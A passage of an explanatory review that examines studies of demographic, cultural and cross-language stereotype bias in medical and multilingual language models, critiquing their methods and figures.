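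The flip rates for four of the five models may also have no control. When the models gave explanations, the neutral sentence changed none of these four models' answers. One of the four was Llama-3.1-8B, which changed 20% to 28% of its answers after a single cultural detail. The neutral sentence had changed at least six of Llama's answers in the letter-only test, so a rate of exactly zero is hard to believe for such an unstable model. The researchers may have reused the original answers by mistake.

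### Guesses about diet and disease

The researchers used GPT-5.2 to find explanations that relied on the patient's identity or region, then read flagged cases themselves. A common error was to claim without support that a disease is more frequent in the patient's group. In several explanations, the model attributed the symptoms to a diet or lifestyle that the question never mentioned. It gave these guesses more weight than the stronger clinical findings and chose a wrong option. GPT-4 may have done something similar when it ranked gonorrhoea above glandular fever for some teenagers with a sore throat.

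The paper gives no count for each kind of error, but it reports how often the flagged explanations ended in a wrong answer. For GPT-5.2, 63 of 117 (54%) did, while the model's accuracy figures imply that about 5% of its other explanations did. Culture may have led the model to the wrong answer in the flagged cases, or the model may have relied on culture when a question was too hard.

The corresponding figures for DeepSeek-R1 can't be right, because they show 478 wrong answers among its flagged explanations, while its accuracy implies only about 113 across all the cultural versions. The check on the flagging is also limited. Two people labelled 50 explanations and agreed well (a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that doesn't show how well GPT-5.2 agreed with them.

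### Gay, straight, Catholic, Muslim or atheist

In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested nine models on 2,364 MedQA questions about adults. Just before the final question in each item, they inserted a sentence giving the patient's sexual orientation ("homosexual" or "heterosexual"), religion (Catholic, Muslim or atheist), or both. They left out items that already mentioned sexual orientation or religion, and analysed psychiatry questions separately.

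| Model | Original accuracy | Change with "heterosexual" | Change with "homosexual" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | −0.8 points | −1.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.3% | −1.7 points | −2.9 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4% | −1.4 points | −3.1 points |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.4% | −2.7 points | −7.2 points |

GPT-5.1 answered 32 fewer questions correctly when the patient was labeled "homosexual" and 19 fewer when the label was "heterosexual". For OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, the declines were 170 and 63. Across all nine models, accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 points for gay patients and 1.2 points for straight ones, so the drop with the straight label was nearly half as large. The heterosexual label similarly led models to recommend mental health assessments for emergency patients.

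The remaining gap is probably real, because all nine models did worse with "homosexual" than with "heterosexual". But the difference in accuracy was statistically significant for only two of them, OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-4.1-mini. Religion by itself had less effect. On average, adding "Muslim" lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, "Catholic" by 0.8 and "atheist" by 0.6.

A sentence about sexual orientation looks odd just before the question, so a model might treat it as a hint. Testoni and Calixto tested this on four models by moving the label to the patient's opening description. The drop for gay patients roughly halved, but the drop for straight patients also shrank. In three of the four models, the gap between the two labels hardly changed, so the placement doesn't explain it.

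The paper also concludes that combining sexual orientation and religion does more harm than either alone, but its accuracy figures are less clear. The combined drop exceeded the sum of the two separate drops in only 8 of 27 cases. OpenBioLLM-70B lost 7.2 points when the patient was gay but only 2.7 when the patient was gay and Muslim, which a simple build-up of prejudice wouldn't produce.

One model error shown in the paper plainly reflects a stereotype. In an exam question given without answer options, the patient came from a homeless shelter and had a history of heavy drinking, injecting drugs and hepatitis C. He had jaundice, fluid in the abdomen and failing kidneys. GPT-5.1 correctly attributed the kidney failure to his liver disease when the case described him as heterosexual, but diagnosed kidney disease caused by HIV when it described him as homosexual. Injecting drugs is a risk factor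 for HIV, but he had injected drugs in both versions.

The other printed error is harder to call a stereotype. A medical version of Llama changed a woman's diagnosis from osteoarthritis to gout when her label changed from straight to gay. No familiar stereotype connects gay women with gout, so the label may just have changed an answer that was already unstable. The accuracy figures count both kinds of error together.

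GPT-5.1 was more sensitive to sexual orientation on open questions, which gave no answer options. Adding "homosexual" to these questions lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points, compared with 0.6 for "heterosexual". A doctor using a model rarely supplies four possible diagnoses, so the multiple-choice results may understate the problem for this model. GPT-5-mini graded the open answers, and its marks matched those of an intensive care doctor 89% of the time.

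### When a model should call a doctor

A hospital could accept a model's answer when the model is confident and call a clinician when it isn't. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct.

Testoni and Calixto didn't ask the models how sure they were. They ran each question ten times, shuffling the options, and measured how much the answers varied. If $p_j$ is the share of runs in which the model chose option $j$, its confidence is

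$$c=1-\frac{-\sum_j p_j\log p_j}{\log 4}.$$

Ten identical answers give a confidence of 1, and a five–five split gives 0.5. A nine–one split gives about 0.77, so this confidence isn't quite the probability of being right.

When "homosexual" was added to the case, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 3.1 points, or about 72 questions, but its average confidence fell by only 0.1 points, so a clinician monitoring its confidence would have had almost no warning. OpenBioLLM-70B's accuracy also fell, but its confidence fell by 5.5 points. A hospital that referred the model's low-confidence cases to a doctor would therefore refer more gay patients, which would catch some of the extra errors but could also make those patients wait longer.

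A hospital should check how many of the answers its rule accepts are wrong for each group, because the rule can send both groups to a doctor equally often and still miss more errors in one. Suppose it accepts 800 of a model's 1,000 answers about straight patients and 800 of 1,000 about gay patients, and sends the rest to a doctor. If 16 of the accepted answers about straight patients are wrong and 40 of those about gay patients are wrong, gay patients get two and a half times as many unchecked mistakes. The study didn't test such a rule, so how often this would happen is unknown.

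The abstract's phrase "calibration crisis" is too strong for the measured changes. The paper's main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The "homosexual" label raised Llama-3.1-70B's score by 29%, but only from about 0.08 to about 0.10. The Brier score also rises when a model makes more mistakes, even if its calibration stays the same.

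The average gap between confidence and accuracy is a more direct measure. It widened by 0.01 to 3.6 percentage points across the nine models, and GPT-5.1 had the smallest change. The kidney case is still worrying because GPT-5.1 was highly confident in its HIV diagnosis, so a rule based on confidence would probably have let that answer through.

### Benchmarks that search for failures

DiversityMedQA, a 2024 benchmark, also adds demographic details to MedQA questions. Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri give the example of an added sentence saying the patient is of African descent. Benchmarks like this estimate the effect of a plain demographic label, and that effect is often small.

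In *AMQA*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for larger effects. They started with 801 MedQA questions and had models write descriptions likely to provoke a biased answer. If a description did not mislead GPT-4o-mini, a model could revise it up to twice. They later renamed the benchmark FairMedQA. According to *Replication Package for Creating the FairMedQA Benchmark* (2026), each item includes the original question, a version with no demographic details and six variants (Black, White, female, male, low socioeconomic status and high socioeconomic status).

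GPT-4.1 was the least biased of the five models in the 2025 test, but was still 14.9 points more accurate for White patients than for Black ones. Qwen-Max's gap was 29.1 points. GPT-4o's racial gap was 18.7 points on this test, compared with 4.2 on an earlier benchmark that swapped one attribute at a time.

These figures come from a search for failures, so they don't estimate how often a model would fail ordinary patients. The variants also change much more than race. In the example Xiao and colleagues print, the White man is heterosexual, lives in an affluent suburb and has had a hearing test before treatment at a leading cancer centre. The Black man is bisexual. The hearing test is a clue to the answer, because the question is about a drug that damages hearing and doctors often test patients' hearing before prescribing it. With so many differences, nobody can attribute the gap to race alone.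 FairMedQA is more useful for finding cases where a model fails, which clinicians can then examine one detail at a time.

### Models that overlook local medicine

In all of these tests, any response to culture counts as a mistake. In *Africa Health Check*, Nimo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested for the opposite failure, in which a model gives Western advice and neglects local practice. They collected more than 130 country-remedy pairs from ten African countries, keeping only herbal remedies that published research described as about as safe and effective as a standard drug.

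Researchers gave three small medical models a description of a patient and measured which of two treatments each model gave the higher probability as a continuation. Without worked examples in the prompt, BioMistral-7B favoured the Western treatment about 73% of the time, and the other two models did so about 80% of the time. Some of this preference may come from drug names being more common than plant names in the training text. Telling the models what role to play reduced the preference in BioMistral-7B but strengthened it in UltraMedical-8B.

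Nimo and colleagues tested five models on a multiple-choice version with two herbs and two Western drugs as the options. One of the herbs was always the correct answer. When shown only the options, BioMistral-7B chose a herb 52% of the time, close to chance. When the question described the patient and country, it chose a herb 98% of the time, but it picked the right one (49.5% of cases) about as often as the wrong one (48.7%). The other four models did somewhat better but still picked the wrong herb in 37% to 38% of cases.

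The question specified a traditional herbal plant, so a model could reject the Western drugs without any knowledge of the country. The result still suggests that a developer who rewarded models for mentioning local remedies could end up with one that confidently recommends the wrong plant.

The paper's example of good advice about malaria in Nigeria mentions bitter leaf, a widely used local remedy. This makes sense because a doctor needs to know what the patient has already taken, but recommending bitter leaf instead of an antimalarial drug could be fatal. Nimo and colleagues acknowledge that a herb and a drug may not always be equally effective, but they assume equal effectiveness in their scoring.

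### Using culture without assuming it

A model can therefore make a mistake by using a patient's culture or by ignoring it. Removing all such details from the record would prevent some stereotypes, but Testoni and Calixto point out that the details can be clinically relevant and that other parts of the record may still imply them.

The details in a case matter for the facts they establish. If a patient takes insulin, the fact that he is fasting for Ramadan may explain why he fainted. Describing him only as Muslim doesn't establish that he is fasting, because many Muslims with chronic illnesses don't fast.

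| What the case states | A sensible response | A mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is Muslim and takes insulin | Ask whether he plans to fast | Assume that he is fasting |
| He has fasted all day, took his insulin and fainted | Check for low blood sugar at once | Dismiss the fast as a cultural detail |
| A patient in Nigeria has malaria | Prescribe an antimalarial drug and ask about herbal remedies | Recommend bitter leaf instead of the drug |

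A model that can talk to the patient can often avoid both errors by asking a question, but an exam question doesn't allow that. The existing tests also each reward one extreme. A model that ignored every cultural detail would never change its answers in the MedQA tests, while one that always favoured traditional medicine would never choose a Western drug in the African test. A better benchmark would pair cases that share a detail that matters in only one of them. For example, fasting should change a model's advice for a patient who takes insulin, but not for one who needs an X-ray of a broken wrist.

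## Stereotypes that cross from one language to another

The prompts that named Canada or Norway, or mentioned evening prayer at a mosque, were all in English, but people consult the same models in Hindi, Chinese and dozens of other languages. A multilingual model stores what it learns from all its languages in one set of parameters, so a belief common in American writing might affect the answer a patient in Delhi gets in Hindi. Most of the evidence for this cross-language leakage comes from outside medicine.

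### Thirty groups and four countries

*Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries* (Cao, Sotnikova et al., 2025) compares what people in four countries think of various social groups with what three models associate with those groups in each country's language. The models were GPT-3.5 and Google's older mBERT and mT5, none of which is current.

The researchers first recruited 286 people online who lived or had lived in the United States, Russia, China or India, and kept the 151 who passed checks on attention and consistency. Each person picked four groups they knew and rated how their society sees each group, not how they see it themselves. They used 16 sliders, each running between two opposite traits, such as powerless and powerful or cold and warm, for a total of 32 traits.

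Of the 30 groups, the researchers expected ten, such as men and poor people, to be stereotyped similarly everywhere, and eight, such as immigrants and Black people, to be stereotyped differently from place to place. The other 12 were each specific to one country, such as Texans in the United States and the Hui, a mostly Muslim minority in China.

To measure GPT-3.5's associations, Cao and colleagues asked it to choose a theme for a story about a group. It could pick either of two traits or neither, and they asked ten times for each pair of traits. For the other two models, they used scores for how readily each model would complete a sentence about the group with the trait. They then fitted this equation for each model and language:

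$$M_t=\alpha_{en}H_{en}+\alpha_{ru}H_{ru}+\alpha_{zh}H_{zh}+\alpha_{hi}H_{hi}+\beta L_t+C.$$

Here $M_t$ is the model's score for a group and trait in the target language $t$, and the four $H$ terms are the American, Russian, Chinese and Indian ratings of the same group and trait. $L_t$ is the score from a model trained only on language $t$, which should account for what the multilingual model could have learned from that language alone. $C$ is a constant, and the regression also allows for differences between traits.

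Each $\alpha$ measures how much the model's score rises with that country's rating when everything else stays the same. If the target language is Chinese, the researchers count an $\alpha_{en}$ significantly above zero as leakage from English to Chinese.

GPT-3.5 had seven of the 12 possible significant flows, compared with three for mBERT and two for mT5. English stereotypes influenced the other three languages, and Russian and Hindi stereotypes influenced English. The paper's examples suggest that the other two flows ran from Russian to Chinese and from Hindi to Russian.

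The coefficients were small. GPT-3.5's largest, for English to Chinese and English to Hindi, were 0.02, while those for the single-language models were 0.05 to 0.07. The paper doesn't state the scale of the scores in the regression, so 0.02 is hard to interpret. If all the scores ran from 0 to 1, moving a group from one end of the American scale to the other would raise GPT-3.5's score by only 2% of its range.

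### Immigrants and the Hui

Immigrants are the study's best example. American and Russian ratings of them were similar (a correlation of 0.74), but Chinese ratings were nearly unrelated to either (0.10 and 0.16) and mostly favourable. GPT-3.5 nevertheless associated immigrants with "threatening", "dishonest" and "repellent" in Chinese. Chinese respondents' views of their own society can't explain this, but the model could still have learned the association from Chinese text, since Chinese news also covers immigration to America and Europe.

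The Hui example is weaker evidence. None of the 76 people who took the Russian and Hindi surveys picked the Hui as a group they knew, but GPT-3.5 associated the Hui with traits such as "religious", "traditional" and "threatening". Cao and colleagues treat this as leakage from Chinese. Their regression doesn't support that for Hindi, because the only significant flow of stereotypes into Hindi in GPT-3.5 came from English.

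A simpler possible explanation is that a model had learned only that the Hui are Muslims and applied a stereotype of Muslims it already had in Russian or Hindi. The survey found similar stereotypes of Muslims in all four countries, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.94.

Some of the stereotypes that seemed to cross were positive. Gay men and lesbians became more "likable" and "confident" in GPT-3.5's Russian, Chinese and Hindi, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the influence of English.

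### Why the regression can't show that a stereotype travelled

The direct way to test for leakage from English would be to retrain the model without English text, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't do with GPT-3.5. To control for each language's own influence, they used a version of BERT, a much smaller and older kind of model trained on different text. If GPT-3.5 learned a stereotype from Chinese text and the Chinese BERT didn't, the regression may attribute that stereotype to another country that shares it.

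In an invented example, a model learns its Chinese associations entirely from Chinese text. Chinese survey ratings match that text well but not perfectly, with a correlation of $r=0.8$. American ratings also resemble it, with a correlation of $s=0.6$, because the two countries share many stereotypes. If the errors in the Chinese ratings are random, a regression on both sets of ratings gives the American ones a standardised coefficient of

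$$\frac{s(1-r^2)}{1-s^2r^2}=\frac{0.6\times 0.36}{1-0.36\times 0.64}\approx 0.28.$$

The Chinese ratings get about 0.67. No stereotype has crossed between the languages in this example, yet the regression shows a clear flow from English to Chinese. A single-language control would shrink this false result, but most of it would remain if the control were poor. Random error is a concern here because only about seven people rated each group in each language.

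The p-values are also too low. One slider position gives the human scores for both "powerless" and "powerful", so the 960 combinations of group and trait contain at most 480 separate human ratings.

People may have spread some of the stereotypes between languages before any model did. Depending on the country, 28% to 44% of the Russian, Indian and Chinese respondents regularly read American social media, and only 5% never did. If someone in China picks up an American stereotype and repeats it in Chinese, a model can learn it from Chinese text alone.

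### Multilingual models that seemed less biased

In *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024), Nie, Fromm and colleagues trained five models from scratch on one language each (English, German, French, Italian or Spanish) and a sixth on equal parts of all five languages. Each model had just under three billion parameters and was trained on 52 billion tokens.

The researchers translated two English bias tests into the other four languages. One test compares the probability a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence with the probability it assigns to a version about a different group. The other asks questions such as which of two people stayed in the car after an accident, often without giving enough information to answer. On both tests, the multilingual model was less biased than the single-language model in every language.

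The multilingual model was also worse at reading comprehension, having been trained on only a fifth as much text in each language. On a reading test with four options, where guessing would score 25%, it scored 27% to 30%, compared with 32% to 35% for the single-language models. On the question-answering test, it did better when the correct answer was that the text didn't give enough information, but worse when the text contained the answer. A model with very poor comprehension may look unbiased because it gives cautious answers or treats both sentences alike.

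These results are compatible with leakage, since mixing languages could spread a stereotype to new languages and weaken it in each of them. Nie and colleagues measured the total amount of bias, not which language it came from, and their tests would miss a stereotype that exists in Italy but not in America. They also note that five European languages may already share many stereotypes.

### Audits from 2026

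Another problem with translated tests is that they describe situations from American life. *From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) used 12,000 Reddit posts that people had written in English, Spanish, French or German. Each post contained a stereotype about gender, race or religion. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, chose ten times between the stereotyped wording and its counterpart. All six are also older models.

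If a model picks the stereotyped wording $X$ times out of ten, its score for that post is

$$B=\frac{2|X-5|}{10}.$$

The score is 0 if a model chooses each wording five times and 1 if it chooses either wording all ten times. It measures how consistently the model chooses, not whether it prefers the stereotype. The average was 0.250 for English, 0.284 for French, 0.315 for Spanish and 0.319 for German. Choosing by fair coin toss, ten times per post, would give an average of 0.246.

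The three commercial models scored below 0.246 in 11 of their 12 averages by language. Independent choices would almost never produce that result over 3,000 posts. One possible cause is that the models often picked whichever option came first. Sun balanced the order of the options, so a model that always picked the first one would split close to five–five and appear perfectly fair.

Scores in the audit also varied within one language. Posts from Australian forums scored 0.279 and those from Canadian forums 0.220, a gap nearly as large as the one between German and English. The posts differ in topic and wording as well as language, and Sun doesn't claim that language or country caused the differences in score.

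*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal workings of three open-weight models. One test question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab by phone, and asks who was uncomfortable with the technology. Even when the text said that the grandson was struggling, Llama-3.1-8B answered "the grandfather" in Dutch, though it answered correctly in English, Spanish and Turkish.

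To test whether a model uses the same internal features across languages, the researchers used software that splits its activity into thousands of features. They picked features that responded differently to stereotyped answers, switched them off one at a time, and measured how the model's bias changed in English, Spanish and Dutch. Only 6% to 18% of the tested features had a similar effect in all three languages.

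That range depends heavily on the tool. For the same Llama model, one set of features gave 18% and another gave 7%. The criterion is also strict, because it requires the standard deviation of the effects to be less than half their average size. A feature whose removal lowered bias by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09 in the three languages would fail, even though it clearly matters in all three. The true amount of sharing could therefore be higher.

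A stereotype could pass from one language to another through a feature they share, but finding such a feature doesn't show that this happened. The model could have learned the same stereotype separately from English, Spanish and Dutch text and stored it in one place. Tumurchuluun and colleagues also found that stereotyped answers were easiest to detect in the middle layers of the models, while the last layer had the most influence on the output. A model can therefore share information between two languages in its middle layers and still answer differently in each.

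### Nationality in a medical benchmark

*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest multilingual tests of medical answers. It has 28,800 items in 15 languages, from English and Chinese to Hausa and Somali, and covers 18 tasks, including truthfulness, privacy and fairness. The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For the nationality test, researchers replaced the nationality in a medical passage with a blank, asked each model to fill it in, and calculated how skewed the answers were. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the least skewed answers. Three specialised medical models gave the most skewed, particularly in languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Nepali.

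Skewness is a poor measure of favouritism. It appears to describe how many times a model named each nationality, and it ignores the size of the imbalance. Suppose a model fills 100 blanks from a list of ten nationalities. It could name one of them 91 times and the others once each, or name one of them 19 times and the others nine times each. In both cases the skewness is

$$\frac{10-2}{\sqrt{10-1}}\approx 2.67.$$

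A model that strongly favors one nationality can get the same score as a model with only a mild preference. The score also doesn't identify the nationality or the disease. If a model usually produces "Indian" for a Hindi passage, that may simply reflect where most Hindi speakers live. Leakage between languages would be more plausible if a nationality that English text links to a disease also appeared for that disease in Swahili output, even though Swahili speakers don't make the connection.

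CLINIC's stereotype task covers only gender. Models fill a blank in a medical sentence, and Ghosh and colleagues count how often the models choose a gender-neutral term. GPT-4o-mini did so 42% of the time in the languages with the most training text, 59% in the middle group and 16% in the group with the least. Grammar could explain part of this. Bengali, in the middle group, uses the same pronouns for men and women, so a model can give a neutral answer just by using a pronoun, whereas Russian pronouns usually reveal the person's sex.

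### Depression in six countries

A model can also fail by treating patients from every culture alike. Clinical psychologists have often found that depressed patients in China, Japan and India report more bodily symptoms, such as tiredness, while Western patients report more psychological ones, such as low mood. In one study, 60% of Chinese patients in Malaysia presented with bodily symptoms, compared with 13% of White patients in Australia. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models reproduce this pattern.

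Each model had to imagine a depressed person from one of six countries and pick that person's symptoms from a list of 14, five of which were bodily. The researchers varied how many symptoms the model could pick and whether the prompt explicitly mentioned culture, and ran each version 100 times. With English prompts, only three of 30 settings matched the clinical pattern. The models mostly chose fatigue and depressed mood, whatever the person's country.

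Sakai and colleagues then used prompts in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi for the patients from China, Japan and India. The match improved in 15 of 30 settings, about as many as expected if language made no difference. Only a small DeepSeek model improved significantly, while GPT-4o matched the pattern less well.

Even DeepSeek's improvement is hard to interpret, because the questions about American, Canadian and Australian patients stayed in English. The model might have picked more bodily symptoms for any patient when it read the list in Chinese. Asking about an American patient in Chinese would have separated the effect of language from that of nationality.

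It's also debatable whether a model should reproduce the pattern, because the clinical evidence is less uniform than the East–West summary suggests. One of the studies Sakai and colleagues cite found that Australian patients reported depressed mood more often than Chinese patients, while another found that Chinese patients reported it more often than Canadians. Results can also depend on whether researchers use interviews or questionnaires.

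Sakai and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that knows a user's country could emphasize bodily symptoms more for people from Eastern countries. But 40% of the Chinese patients in Malaysia didn't present with such symptoms, and a chatbot that followed this advice too closely would stereotype them.

### Illness stigma in Chinese and English

Safety News' *AI Chatbots play growing role from hiring to health care* describes a study of 51 scenarios in English and Chinese. In one, Nick tells a group of roommates that he is healthy, is HIV-positive or has a mental health condition, and the model writes what they decide after discussing it privately. The models were 13 to 17 times as likely to write a negative story about a character with a health condition as about a healthy one, and people who completed the same stories were up to 23 times as likely.

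Models showed this pattern in both languages, which is different from showing more stigma in Chinese. The stories also measure what a model predicts people will do, so a model that predicts the roommates will reject Nick may be accurate about other people's prejudice without being prejudiced itself.

The direct comparison of the two languages comes from *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers mental illness but not HIV. Its authors gave GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen3 several standard questionnaires in both languages. Scores were generally higher in Chinese, meaning more stigma, but the size of the gap varied a lot:

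| Model and measure | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, perceived stigma of depression | 2.73 | 2.21 |
| GPT-4o, personal stigma towards mental illness | 4.44 | 4.39 |
| Qwen3, perceived public stigma of mental illness | 3.30 | 3.30 |

The gap in the first row, 0.57 standard deviations, was GPT-4o's largest difference in social stigma. The gap in the second row is only 0.06. Perceived stigma concerns what other people think, so much of GPT-4o's shift may be a claim about society rather than greater stigma in the model itself. But both models also scored higher in Chinese on personal stigma towards depression.

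The language of a prompt can affect advice as well as attitudes. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models judged the same depression to be more severe when prompted in English than in Chinese, and were more likely to recommend that a friend see a therapist. According to the paper, this is consistent with an earlier study of people. A bilingual person could therefore get less encouragement to seek help by asking in Chinese.

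These differences suggest that a model's stereotypes in each language have stayed at least partly separate, and none of them proves that a stereotype spread from one language to another. If American attitudes to mental illness had spread into a model's Chinese, its Chinese answers should have become more like its English ones.

*Implicit bias in digital health* suggests that each language may call up a different part of the training text, with its own attitudes. This explanation doesn't require leakage between languages. The paper compares the effect to surveys in which the language of an interview changes people's answers. Translation could contribute too, if "somewhat agree" sounds stronger in one language than in the other.

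### How to test whether a stereotype travels

A convincing experiment has to control which language contains the stereotype. The simplest way is to invent a stereotype, such as the claim that people from a made-up country exaggerate their pain. Researchers could add the claim to part of the training text and then ask a model in Chinese whether a patient from that country should get a strong painkiller. They would need to train three models that differ only in where the claim appears in that text.

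| Model | Claim in the English text | Claim in the Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No |
| Leakage test | Yes | No |
| Direct learning | No | Yes |

All three would read neutral passages about the invented country in both languages, so that each model knew its name. If the control refuses the painkiller to 10% of these patients and the leakage-test model refuses it to 16%, the extra 6 points came from English. If the model that learned the claim in Chinese refuses it to 40%, the share of the effect that crossed is

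$$\frac{16-10}{40-10}=20\%.$$

The researchers would have to train each model several times with different random starting points, because two models trained on the same text can also give different answers. They should include patients from a second invented country, about which the training text makes no such claim, to check that the model hasn't become less likely to prescribe painkillers to patients in general. Nie and colleagues have shown that training several matched models is practical when the models are small. It would cost less to start with an existing open-weight model and train it further on the added passages.

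A test with an invented claim would show that stereotypes can cross from one language to another, but not that a familiar one has. To test whether the false belief that Black patients feel less pain has crossed from English to Chinese, researchers could replace the English passages that express it with neutral medical text, then retrain the model with its Chinese text unchanged. If the model's Chinese answers then treated Black patients' pain more fairly, the English passages must have contributed to the bias in its earlier Chinese answers.

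## Associations inside the model and attempts to remove them

Retraining a model to trace a stereotype to its source is expensive and requires the training text. Researchers can also study a finished model by giving it indirect tests or by reading and changing its internal activity. Finding an association this way may suggest how to remove it.

### Sorting words between two groups of patients

Developers train chatbots not to express open prejudice, and this largely works on direct tests. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 ambiguous questions that invited a stereotype, and 98% of the time it correctly answered that there wasn't enough information. They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair social groups with good and bad words. Their version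 instead gave the model a list of words and told it to write one of two group names after each.

*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, which *PLOS One* published in May 2026, applies this test to medicine. It covers ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several DeepSeek and Qwen models, none of them current. Each model got 50 prompts for each of 24 comparisons. In one comparison, it had to divide words such as "adherent", "reliable", "resistant" and "non-compliant" between Caucasian and African American patients. In the clearer notation of Bai and colleagues, the score for that comparison is

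$$\text{bias}=\frac{\text{good words given to White}}{\text{all words given to White}}+\frac{\text{bad words given to Black}}{\text{all words given to Black}}-1.$$

Suppose the list has eight good words and eight bad ones. If the model assigns six good words and two bad ones to White patients, and the rest to Black patients, the score is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. The score would be 0 if both kinds of words were split evenly, and 1 if all the good words went to White patients and all the bad ones to Black patients.

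The average score across all models and comparisons was 0.38, and race had the highest average of the six categories, at 0.61. ChatGPT-4o scored 0.997 on the compliance comparison, which means it assigned almost all the positive words to White patients and almost all the negative ones to Black patients.

The score measures how consistently a model sorts the words, so a modest preference can look extreme. Once a model has written "Caucasian" after "adherent", it tends to write it after the other positive words too. If a model starts in the stereotyped direction 70% of the time and always sorts the remaining words to match the first, its average score is 0.4, close to the average in the study. ChatGPT-4o's score of 0.997 would require a much stronger preference.

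Some high scores also don't clearly reflect stereotypes. ChatGPT-4o scored 0.98 for linking words such as "effective" and "scientific" with Western medicine, and words such as "superstitious" and "unproven" with traditional Chinese medicine. Many Western treatments have stronger evidence behind them, but the test counts this answer as bias, just as it does the one about Black patients.

### Choosing between two patients

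The study's other main test measured how often the model's decisions followed stereotypes. In one prompt, the model had to write short profiles of a White patient and a Black patient, then decide which was more likely to be described as "adherent" and which as "resistant". Across all topics, 66.4% of valid decisions followed the stereotype, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased model. In the paper's example, ChatGPT-4o labeled John, the White patient, "adherent" and Marcus, the Black patient, "resistant". The stated reason was that Marcus had "expressed distrust", a detail that was not in the prompt.

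Forcing a model to choose between two people can reveal an association that doesn't show when it judges each person separately. Suppose a model internally estimates an 81% chance that one patient will take his medicine and a 79% chance that another will. Asked about each man separately, it would answer that he probably will. Asked to pick one, it could choose the same man every time. Bai and colleagues found GPT-4 less biased when it judged one person at a time. They suggest that developers may have strengthened the bias in comparisons by training models on people's choices between pairs of answers.

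But requiring a choice can also create a difference between the patients. The prompt in the *PLOS One* study set out both tasks at once, so the model had already been told to label one patient resistant when it wrote the profiles. This guaranteed a resistant patient in every pair, whereas in an ordinary answer both could have been adherent. The 66.4% is still evidence of an association, because a fair model would have made the White patient resistant half the time.

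A model may also interpret such a prompt as a request for stereotypes. In an example from *Could you be wrong* (2025), a user followed the word test with the question "could you be wrong?", and ChatGPT's reply suggested that it had interpreted the original prompt that way. This is weak evidence, because models often change their account when a user challenges them.

Answer format affects how much bias models show outside medicine too. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave three small models the same questions as multiple choice, as an agreement scale and as free text. Multiple choice produced the strongest stereotyping, even though "undetermined" was one of the options. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three on multiple choice and the least biased in free text.

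Less stereotyping didn't always mean better answers. In one passage, a girl found her maths class too easy and a boy was afraid of failing it. Asked who was bad at maths, Llama 8B picked the girl in multiple choice and wrote "Neither of them" in free text. The expected answer was the boy. The effect of a forced choice doesn't always appear, since the earlier audit that compared rating with ranking found no reversal.

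### Whether the associations predict decisions

The *PLOS One* study concludes that stronger associations predicted more discriminatory choices, but its own figures show the opposite. For gender, the odds ratio was 0.055, so each extra point on the word score cut the odds of a discriminatory choice by about 95%. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that strong associations trigger a model's safety training. The researchers may also have coded one of the variables backwards, in which case the correct odds ratio would be 1/0.055, an 18-fold increase. Bai and colleagues found that each extra point multiplied the odds by about 2.7 in GPT-4.

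The word test also predicts decisions poorly when results are averaged by category. Religion had a low word score (0.18) but the most biased decisions, while socioeconomic status had a high word score (0.56) but the least biased decisions. A hospital that used the word test to decide which biases to look for would have checked socioeconomic status before religion.

The researchers also changed patients' demographic labels in real case reports from a Boston hospital, and report that ChatGPT-4o's recommendations shifted in 90% of cases. The article leaves the details to a supplement and doesn't give the number of reports or how often the recommendations shifted between runs when the labels stayed the same. The 90% is therefore hard to interpret, because a model that words its recommendations differently on every run could produce the same figure even if the labels had no effect.

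Step-by-step reasoning may weaken the associations in some models. The *PLOS One* study reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model failed to mitigate bias, though that model's average word score was 0.32, compared with 0.47 for the standard model. Apsel and Jones (2026) used the original, non-medical word test on four model families in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*.

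| Family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT row compares two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not be the only cause of that drop. Apsel and Jones found no similar drop for associations unrelated to social groups, such as the link between the word "cause" and bad events. Perhaps reasoning helps some models detect a stereotype and apply their training against it. That would lower the score on an obvious test of prejudice more than it would change an ordinary diagnosis.

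### A feature for Black patients

These tests infer an association from a model's answers. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, looked for it inside two of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, $h$. A sparse autoencoder is a separate program that rewrites this list as a sum of simpler patterns, called features:

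$$h\approx b+\sum_i z_i w_i.$$

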